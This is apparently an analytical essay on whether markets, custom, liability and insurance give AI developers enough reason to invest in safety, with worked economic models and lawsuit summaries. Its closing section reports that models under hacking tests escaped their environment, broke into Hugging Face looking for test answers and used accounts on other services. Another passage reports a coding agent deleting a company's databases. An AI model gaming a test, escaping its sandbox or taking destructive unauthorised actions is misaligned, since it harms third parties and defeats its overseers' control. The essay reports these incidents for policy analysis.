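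They also point out that some safety work makes AI systems more capable, which weakens the argument because a developer can sell the improvement. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably protects people and pleases customers, so developers have a reason to fund it even if competitors eventually copy it. A developer can also keep more of the benefit by keeping a method secret, but other companies' systems then stay less safe than they could be.

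Copying by rivals is a better explanation for why safety methods are missing than for why developers don't use existing ones. Once a developer has published a good way to test for dangerous abilities, its rivals can use the method for free, but each still has to pay to run the test on every new model. The cost of research therefore doesn't explain why a rival would skip the test. Hemel's model fits the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in risk analysis, where developers have no good method to copy. It fits governance less well, since most companies leave out commitments that a competitor has already published.

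A company may still not know whether a commitment is worth its cost. When developers go without independent reviews of their safety tests, the reviews might not be worth their cost, or each developer might be waiting for another to find out whether they are.

The Frontier Model Forum resembles the association in Hemel's example. Several of the largest developers fund it, and it lists identifying best practices among its priorities. Its few members should find it easier to split the cost of a study than 100 tug owners would. Hemel's model also leaves out the firm that makes the radios, which could pay for the study and recover the money through sales. Companies that sell AI testing or monitoring could do the same. Insurers might also pay, since they profit from knowing which precautions reduce claims. But AI has no mature group of insurers or certifiers yet, according to *An Initial Assessment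 of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026).

### Has the market tested these practices?

A custom deserves trust when firms have tried different levels of care and seen the results. Hurwitz and Lu describe a cycle that most technologies follow. At first, designs compete and nobody understands the risks well. Accidents and lawsuits then expose weaknesses, industry bodies write down the better practices, and contracts, insurers and regulators eventually require them. This took decades for cars. Hurwitz and Lu place AI at the very beginning of the cycle, and they consider it unusual that governments and companies are already writing standards with little experience to base them on.

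How fast experience accumulates depends on how often the harm occurs. Thousands of users will soon discover that a coding agent deletes files, so a custom about that risk could become informative within months. Experience with a rare disaster accumulates much more slowly. Suppose a round of testing would remove a 1% chance of a very costly accident from each release. A developer that skips it for ten releases in a row still has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. If nine companies each do this, there is about a 40% chance that none of the 90 releases causes an accident. Customers would then have nothing to punish, and skipping the testing would look like good judgment even if it had been well worth its cost.

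The number of companies that share a practice also adds little evidence if they did not choose it independently. The published safety frameworks resemble one another, and a developer writing a new one can read all the others. Twelve similar frameworks may therefore reflect only one or two independent judgments. In Hemel's example, the 100 tugs without radios are no better evidence than a single tug, because every owner lacks the same study.

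Customs can also change when a precaution's cost and benefit to the people it protects stay the same. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first regarded them as a toy. Courts began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only for their own protection, and the practice became standard. Hurwitz and Lu use this example to show how courts and custom affect each other. It also shows that a custom reflects what firms and professionals expect to pay for, which is the private cost-benefit test.

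### How courts are likely to treat AI custom

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases about technologies from industrial machinery to digital platforms. They found that courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and seldom treated a breach as enough on its own to establish fault. Because AI standards are new, Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use them mainly as evidence. For example, an expert witness might base an argument on a standard, or a plaintiff might cite one to show that a safeguard was feasible.

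In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, the judge let Tesla use an industry classification to argue that its driving software belonged to a level at which the driver must supervise at all times. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

A company's own policies may help to show that it took care, but Hurwitz and Lu note that departing from them can be evidence of negligence if doing so increases the risk. A developer that doesn't follow its strict safety framework could be worse off in court than one that promised little. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague, whatever the costs and benefits of the precautions.

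Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already have legal force because American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was common. They cite the *Hooper* case and rely on the account in which tugs commonly had no radio. The principle holds even if that account is wrong, but the NIST framework may be too general to define reasonable care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that the framework lists broad values such as safety and fairness and leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". A jury could not tell from it how much care was required.

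Choi agrees that under ordinary negligence law a developer can't excuse itself by following the customs of an industry that lags. But Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their profession, as courts have traditionally judged doctors and lawyers. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is not negligent. Choi thinks this would leave room for different approaches while AI methods are changing quickly. Developers would still have to explain their customs in court, and courts could punish plainly unacceptable practices.

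Medical malpractice law has itself been moving away from deference to custom. *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, finished a restatement of malpractice law in 2024 that bases the standard of care on what a reasonable physician would do. Custom informs that standard but does not determine it. The comparison between medicine and AI is also weakest where AI is most dangerous to outsiders, because a doctor's patients are customers, while many of the people an AI system could harm have never dealt with its developer.

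Posner would defer to custom because a market has settled on a practice and customers have had the chance to reject it, whereas Choi would defer because AI practices are unsettled and a court has no better standard to impose. A judge who accepted Choi's proposal could therefore excuse a developer for following common practice without any evidence that the practice was efficient.

Lawsuits may be slow to supply that evidence. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* allowed the main claims against Character Technologies to proceed, which raised the prospect of a ruling on what safeguards an AI companion needs. Hurwitz and Lu recount reports in January 2026 that the case and several related ones had been settled on undisclosed terms. The company may well change its product to avoid another lawsuit, but other developers will have no judgment to show them which safeguards would have been worth their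 cost.

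## When do customers make safety profitable?

Posner trusted an industry's customs where customers could leave or refuse to pay full price for a dangerous service. The best case for leaving AI safety to the market also starts with pressure from customers. Safety work that also makes a model more reliable lets its developer charge more or win customers from rivals. A developer that neglects this work damages its reputation, and the people it harms can sue. Askell and colleagues accept that a company expecting to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has reason to treat the benefits of careful development as its own.

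Customers can make safety profitable even if only some of them are experts. A bank can have its security team test a model before signing a contract. If the developer sells the same model to everyone, the bank's testing also protects small businesses and private users who can't run such tests themselves.

### Safety in a supply chain

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at Sofia University, works out how far market incentives lead an AI provider to invest in safety. The provider sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

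The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each agency separately over the access fee. Each agency can then train the model further on its own safety data before deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's data count for less because it is less relevant to travel bookings. The term a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly more data reduces it.

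Each additional data point costs the agency λ and prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so the agency stops when the next one would save less than λ. Counting the provider's contribution, it stops at a total of

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is the profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. If the provider's contribution falls short of k_m, the agency adds the rest. When β is 1, the formula is a square root, so accidents that cost four times as much lead to only twice as much safety data.

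The value of A depends on the competition the agency faces:

A = Mq × 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

M is the number of customers, q is how much each agency would sell per customer with a perfectly trained model, and m is the number of agencies. The parameter γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily customers swap one agency's product for another's.

With three agencies and γ = 0.5, A is 1.11Mq. Tsoy also calculates what would replace A if the agencies chose their safety data to maximise either the whole industry's profit or "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the benefit customers get from their purchases. The comparisons below assume that β is 1 and that the provider contributes little.

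| Aim | Value in place of A | What competing agencies choose, compared with the best level for that aim |
|---|---|---|
| Industry profit | 0.67Mq | 29% more safety data |
| Market welfare | 1.33Mq | 9% less |
| Market welfare minus customers' own accident losses | 2.33Mq | 31% less |

The agencies collect more safety data than is best for the industry because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. They collect less than is best for market welfare because they ignore what customers gain from lower prices. More competition can reverse that shortfall. With γ still at 0.5 and more than seven agencies, they would together collect more than is best for market welfare, although each would collect less than before because it would sell less.

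Market welfare, as Tsoy defines it, leaves out the losses that customers suffer in accidents. The last row includes them, using a formula from the paper's appendix and assuming that customers' uncompensated losses are as large as the agencies' avoidable accident costs and fall just as fast with training. Including these losses can also lower the best level of safety. If training can't prevent most of them, making the product safer, and therefore cheaper, mainly exposes more people to the losses that remain.

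All of this depends on b, which Tsoy assumes without explaining it. Customers in the model respond to prices but not to accidents, and lost reputation is treated as a cost to the agencies. If customers and courts notice only a quarter of the accidents, b may be a quarter as large, and the agencies would then collect half as much safety data.

### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's data helps every agency at once, so the provider is often the cheapest source of safety. But it earns a return on that data only through access fees. It negotiates those fees with each agency separately, after paying for the data, so each agency pays it only part of what the safer model saves. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the provider gets half of the savings. If ρ is 0.5 and the agencies still add data of their own, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would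 be best for the industry.

This shortfall can waste money without making products less safe. If the agencies would add data even when the provider did the right amount, each buys for itself what the provider could have supplied to all of them, and the industry wastes money. If the agencies would have nothing to add once the provider did the right amount, the products are less safe too. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they can't because each negotiates separately.

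Tsoy then adds regulation, assuming the regulator can enforce it perfectly. A minimum standard for the agencies' products changes nothing if it is below k_m and makes products safer if it is above. When an audit forces the provider to collect more data, the agencies collect less themselves. Total safety rises only if the provider's contribution alone exceeds k_m, though a moderate requirement can still save the industry money by reducing duplication. Fines for accidents increase b, and doubling b would raise k_m by 41%. Subsidies for safety data can raise both safety and profits, but the government has to pay for them. Fines and strict standards reduce profits, and a strict enough rule could make the agencies give up AI or drive the provider out of the market.

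Tsoy limits these results to fairly minor errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether customers would pay a developer to prevent a catastrophe.

### Buyers who cannot check

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $6 per customer and saves each customer $10 in expected losses. Customers who could verify the safeguard would pay up to $10 more for it, and the developer would profit. If they can't verify it, a developer without the safeguard can claim to have it too. Customers who think half of such claims are true will pay only $5 extra, which doesn't cover the $6 cost. The careful developer then drops the safeguard, customers learn that the claims are false, and nobody pays extra for them. This is a market failure even though all the losses fall on customers.

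Customers can also wait to see which products cause accidents. Askell and colleagues object that customers and the public are exposed to harm in the meantime, which matters most when the harm is irreversible.

Many users don't know basic facts about the assistants they use. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether the company behind their assistant trained AI on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Users who knew the training policy took more steps to protect themselves, and knowing it made more difference than being one point more concerned on a five-point scale.

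Judging how a model will behave is probably harder than looking up a privacy policy. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI's choices in nine problems about matters such as risk, patience and sharing money. In all nine, their predictions leaned towards what they would have chosen themselves. A buyer who assumes that a model shares their good sense may see little reason to pay for safeguards.

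People seem willing to pay for protection they can count on. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) offered participants a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalised AI tended to bid too much. But few real labels can remove all doubt as this guarantee did. Zou asked users to choose between hypothetical plans, and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations and $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training.

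Both experiments concern harm to the buyer. There is no good study of what customers would pay for a model that is less likely to help someone defraud a stranger.

### What buyers choose

Businesses have more resources to investigate AI products than private users do, and they say they care about more than price. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports on a July survey of 3,003 American business decision-makers. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform, and 75% said the same of security, privacy and data handling. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors, at 52%. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and 22% gave lower cost.

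These answers support the market's defenders on correct output and protection of the buyer's own data. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of safety, since a model can guard a company's files and still help a criminal. An earlier survey by Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes, has a similar problem because it treats "security and safety" as a single reason for changing models. Among organisations changing models, 46% cited that reason, ahead of price at 44%. Menlo Ventures is also an investor in Anthropic, which markets itself as a careful developer. In VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*, an engineering director at one customer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, says Anthropic gives safety and security much higher priority than other developers do.

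However, market shares don't follow the safety grades. Morning Consult found that Google's Gemini was approved or in use at 47% of the largest companies, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise at 44% and Anthropic's Claude at 20%, the reverse of the developers' order in the AI Safety Index. Of the consumers in Zou's study who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, but only 7% of users had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT.

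This doesn't prove that buyers ignore safety. Price, familiarity and what a model does well also affect sales, and Claude might have sold less with a worse safety record. Using Claude may also make people trust it, or people who trust it may be more likely to use it. No good study has isolated what buyers pay for safety. Such a study would have to compare equally capable models that differ in safety, or follow purchases after a model's safety rating changed.

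### Whether incidents cost companies money

Some evidence on reputation comes from event studies, which compare a company's share price after an incident with the price expected from the wider market's movements. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Like Tsoy's travel agencies, these companies deployed AI that went wrong, so b is probably above zero for them at least.

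*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) estimates a much larger average short-term loss of 21%. That estimate is based on five American companies, so one or two extreme cases could account for most of it. Neither study measures what incidents cost the developers of leading models.

Company filings are less direct evidence of what incidents cost. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only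 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or elections.

Companies apparently expect a failing product to hurt their investors, but seldom expect the same of harm spread across society. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk the filings did not cover. This evidence is rough, because lawyers can add a general warning about AI to a filing without anyone estimating the loss.

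The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so customers have to learn about most of them from other sources. Better disclosure might strengthen the market's response, as it may have done at US mines. Allmendinger and colleagues note that injuries there fell after operators had to report their safety records to investors.

No good study measures how bad publicity about safety affects an AI developer's users or revenue. ChatGPT was still the main assistant of most American users in June 2026, ten months after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death, but nobody knows how many users it would have had without the publicity.

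### What lawsuits by users have changed

The parents of that teenager, Adam Raine, accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product and putting profits before child safety. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies causing his death and argues that he misused the chatbot and broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. In economic terms, the two sides disagree about who should have taken the precaution. Under the Hand formula, OpenAI's argument is weak if the company could detect such conversations cheaply, because terms of service are unlikely to stop a suicidal teenager.

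After the parents sued, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. So a lawsuit can change a product well before a court rules. A month later, OpenAI relaxed some restrictions it had introduced over mental health concerns. This could mean that the restrictions made ChatGPT worse for many users while protecting few, or that the pressure on OpenAI had eased.

More families and users have sued since. A San Francisco court now handles twelve cases together, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces details from a motion covering eight of them. Five are wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

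How much these suits will cost OpenAI depends on questions courts haven't settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists several. One is whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability law doesn't apply to services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Others are whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output, and whether Section 230, a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post, applies to that output. Lawyers also disagree about what the *Garcia* ruling decided. The National Law Review says the judge treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open.

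In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a minor, and AI companies may face similar rulings. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished the design of a platform from the content on it, and that people suing AI companies are likely to do the same. Meta expects to win on appeal.

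On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI advertised its chatbot as safe even though the design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Suits like these could help when buyers cannot check safety claims themselves. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to pay more than 6 per customer for a false claim would find it cheaper to add the safeguard than to lie about it. Customers could then believe the claim and pay for the safeguard.

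The states also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT deals with young users and to make OpenAI give up profits from those it harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. No good study has measured whether those protections, or any other change that followed the lawsuits, reduced harm.

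One pair of lawsuits involves both a user and a third party. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in state court, although she took no part in the conversations. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's.

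## Who pays when the person harmed is not a customer?

Suzanne Adams took no part in the chatbot conversations that her estate blames for her death, so she could not have protected herself by choosing another chatbot or paying more for a safer one. Some customers and investors will avoid a company that harms strangers, but for the most part a developer has reason to consider harm to third parties only to the extent that it expects to pay for it.

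### Harms that fall on strangers

Non-consensual intimate imagery is the clearest case, because the person pictured has bought nothing. In a cyberattack, the attacker may be the developer's customer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes an example from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in 2026. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded.

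If a terrorist used a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere and might vastly outnumber the developer's customers. Unlike such misuse, loss of control doesn't require a human wrongdoer. An AI system acts against its developer's intentions and harms strangers as well as the developer. Anthropic lists both dangers among the risks to its investors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. As in other companies' filings, listing a danger doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

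The same AI failure can harm a customer or a stranger. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. PocketOS could switch to another agent, a remedy that a stranger would not have had. The magazine also reports that the FBI recorded $893 million of AI-enabled fraud in the United States in 2025. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of that fraud would save victims about $89 million a year, but might not increase the developer's sales.

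### How much risk a single developer will accept

In *AI Safety and Competition*, the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study how rivalry affects the timing of AI releases. They start with a developer that has no rival, which shows how harm to outsiders affects its decisions without competition.

The developer puts the probability that its system is unsafe at λ. If the system is safe, the developer earns a profit of 1 and consumers gain C beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, society suffers harm of D, of which the developer pays L. C, D and L are multiples of the profit.

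Suppose first that there is one period and no chance to test. The developer expects to earn (1 − λ) − λL, so it releases the system if

λ < 1/(1 + L)

Society also counts the consumers' gain and the whole of the harm. It expects (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD from a release, which is positive if

λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D)

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by 1 + C turns it into 1/(1 + D/(1 + C)). The developer's threshold is therefore the same as society's when

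L = D/(1 + C)

Suppose a safe release earns the developer 1 and benefits others by 3 (C), while an unsafe release causes harm of 40 (D). Liability of 10 is then enough to align the developer's decision with society's interest. The developer pays for only a quarter of the harm, but it also receives only a quarter of the benefit, so release is worthwhile for both as long as the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 9%. If liability is only 2, the developer releases the system at any risk up to 33%. At a risk of 20%, the developer's expected gain is 0.4 and society's expected loss is 4.8.

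Choi and colleagues then add a second period. The developer can either release the system immediately and withdraw it if it causes harm, or spend the first period testing it. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β. The developer gives the second period a weight of δ. If the test is accurate enough to be worth considering, immediate release is best when λ is below 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L). Between that threshold and 1/(1 + (1 − β)L), the developer tests first. Above the second threshold, it abandons the system. The table shows the results for a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems and a developer that weights both periods equally.

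| Developer's liability | One period, no testing: releases below | Two periods: releases untested below | Two periods: tests first up to, and abandons above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 71% |
| 10 (matches society's thresholds) | 9% | 11% | 33% |
| 40 (all the harm) | 2% | 3% | 11% |

A developer with liability of 2 therefore skips testing when the risk is between 11% and 33%, even though society would want the test. This is the kind of market failure that critics of AI developers describe, and it can occur even if the developer has no rivals and its customers are well informed.

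The developer accepts more risk in the two-period case because releasing the system is a way to find out whether it is safe. This helps only if the developer can withdraw the system before it does more harm. A developer can shut down a chatbot, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can recall a pathogen. Choi and colleagues note that learning from a release has no value when withdrawal is impossible.

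### Benefits the developer does not collect

In this model, a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would be too cautious, because it would collect only a quarter of the benefit. With liability of 40, it would not release a system that had a 5% chance of being unsafe, although the release would be worth 1.8 to society on average.

The market's defenders can respond that critics who point to uncompensated victims of AI also need to consider the benefits that developers can't charge for. In Choi and colleagues' terms, this means comparing (D − L)/L, the harm the developer doesn't pay for divided by the harm it does pay for, with C, the benefit it doesn't collect divided by its profit. When harm is 40 and liability is 10, both are 3, and the developer still makes the right choice even though three-quarters of the harm is external.

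Courts can take such benefits into account. In an article summarised by The ALI Adviser, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose AI models, partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people than competing rules do. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay even if it took all reasonable care, would push a developer towards the bottom row of the table.

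But this defence works only for precautions that keep something useful from the public, such as delaying or cancelling a release. Suppose a developer could spend 0.2 on better safeguards that cut the chance of harm by one percentage point without changing the product or its release date. This would save society 0.4, but a developer with liability of 10 would save only 0.1, so it would decline. Consumers would gain 3 either way, so their gain has no bearing on the decision. A developer would get every choice of this kind right only if it were liable for all 40.

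In this example, no single level of liability is right for both decisions. Liability of 10 gives the right release date but too little security, while liability of 40 gives the right security but too few releases. Uncollected benefits are a good argument against making developers wait, but a much weaker one against independent audits or closer monitoring, unless those also cause delays. Uncollected benefits are also smaller when a similar product is already on sale, because users then lose little by waiting for this one.

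### Why liability may fall short

American law already gives people who are not customers a claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. So L is above zero, and the dispute is over how far it falls below the right level.

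One limit on liability is that a firm can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) describes this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. Likewise, an electric company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a developer with $20 billion has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $1 billion. Under strict liability, it would cut the developer's expected payments from $400 million to $200 million, a saving smaller than its cost. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens,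 so it would spend $300 million to save $400 million. A developer with less than $15 billion would skip the precaution under either rule. The advantage of negligence also depends on courts recognising that the precaution was required, which is doubtful while AI safety practices are so unsettled.

A firm also pays less for the harm it causes when victims never sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that this is a different problem from a firm having too few assets to pay, although economists have often treated the two as the same. For AI, the practical difference is that a shortage of lawsuits weakens the incentive to prevent even small harms, whereas a shortage of assets matters only for accidents the firm can't afford.

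The leading developers can afford to pay large damages. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its filing showed $131 billion on hand before the share sale, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company this rich is not judgment-proof against an accident costing a few billion dollars. But its victims could not count on the full $1.3 trillion, because that value depends on future sales, which a disaster would reduce, and Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

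If losing control of AI cost $100 trillion, the figure used earlier to assess Stuart Russell's safety target, Anthropic's entire market value of $1.3 trillion would cover only 1.3% of the loss. By Choi and colleagues' formula, liability limited to that amount would be enough only if consumers gained about 76 times as much from the system as the developer earned.

Victims of smaller harms face obstacles in bringing a case. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Other companies may stand between the developer and the criminal. Lawsuits also become impractical when harm is spread thinly over many people or several jurisdictions. Damage such as election interference doesn't fit the categories that courts usually compensate. Judgments can take years or decades, and most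 claims settle first.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose that victims trace the harm to the developer half the time, sue in half of those cases, and recover half of their losses on average. The developer can then expect to pay 5 for a harm of 40. If the payment is due in five years and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, it is worth about 3.1 today. In the one-period model, the developer would release the system at any risk up to 24%, although the right limit is 9%.

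It is also uncertain whether a developer is liable when someone uses its AI to commit a crime. The developer may escape liability if a court decides that the crime was unforeseeable, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse. AI developers have warned about misuse so often that they would find it hard to call it unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ.

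Liability can also be too high. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any judgment. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that insurers fear "nuclear verdicts", or enormous jury awards, against AI companies. A developer might pay too much for a few conspicuous deaths and nothing for thousands of frauds that nobody can trace.

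Ramakrishnan argues that increasing liability gives developers a reason not to investigate what their models can do, even though they do much of that work. In Choi and colleagues' model, more liability makes a developer less willing to release an untested system, and the developer's test results never count against it in court. In a real case, a record of alarming results could help the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability inadequate without regulators or independent experts who can investigate for themselves.

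### What insurers will cover

Insurance could ease the judgment-proof problem by making more money available to victims. But the fewer assets a firm has relative to the harm it could cause, the less reason it has to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that person would never have had to pay. Insurance can also make a firm less careful, unless the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly.

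The largest AI developers want more insurance than they can buy. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that they would buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but nobody sells that much. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to insure itself. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

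Businesses that use AI may lose liability cover for the harm it causes. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026 but had not yet applied many of them. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no plans to apply the exclusions it was requesting, according to *The coverage gap*.

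Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often promise to cover AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine warns that the limits for AI claims can be low, such as $500,000 on a $5 million policy. Most AI cover is unintended. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI.

Insurers may be excluding AI-related risks because many losses could occur at once, rather than because they consider AI too dangerous. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon says the industry could bear a single loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims arising together from one AI provider's mistake.

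Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims and will rarely face more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. It may refuse to cover the businesses, or charge them much more, even if it doesn't believe AI is any more dangerous. Insurers also charge more when they have only a short history of claims.

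Insurers set premiums by what they expect the policyholder to have to pay, up to the policy's limit, so cheap insurance would not prove that AI is safe. If victims can't trace the harm or can't sue, premiums will be low however much damage the system does. Insurance prices are much better evidence about the policyholder's liability (L) than about the total damage (D), and the dispute over harm to people who aren't customers is about the gap between the two.

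Insurers can still produce useful evidence. Some test a model's error rate before covering it, which amounts to an audit by a company with its own money at stake. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already put some pressure on companies to prevent accidents involving their products. Trout works for an AI insurance company but doesn't expect the market to develop insurance for such accidents by itself, and proposes making it compulsory.

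### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible and had also used accounts on four other services. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had given a similar case as an example of what existing law might already punish. In their example, a model writes a computer worm during a company's own tests, and the worm escapes and damages other people's machines.

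Customers could not have prevented this by refusing to buy a dangerous product, because one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The usual obstacles to a lawsuit were also absent, since the victim was a business that noticed the attack and the developer admitted responsibility within days.

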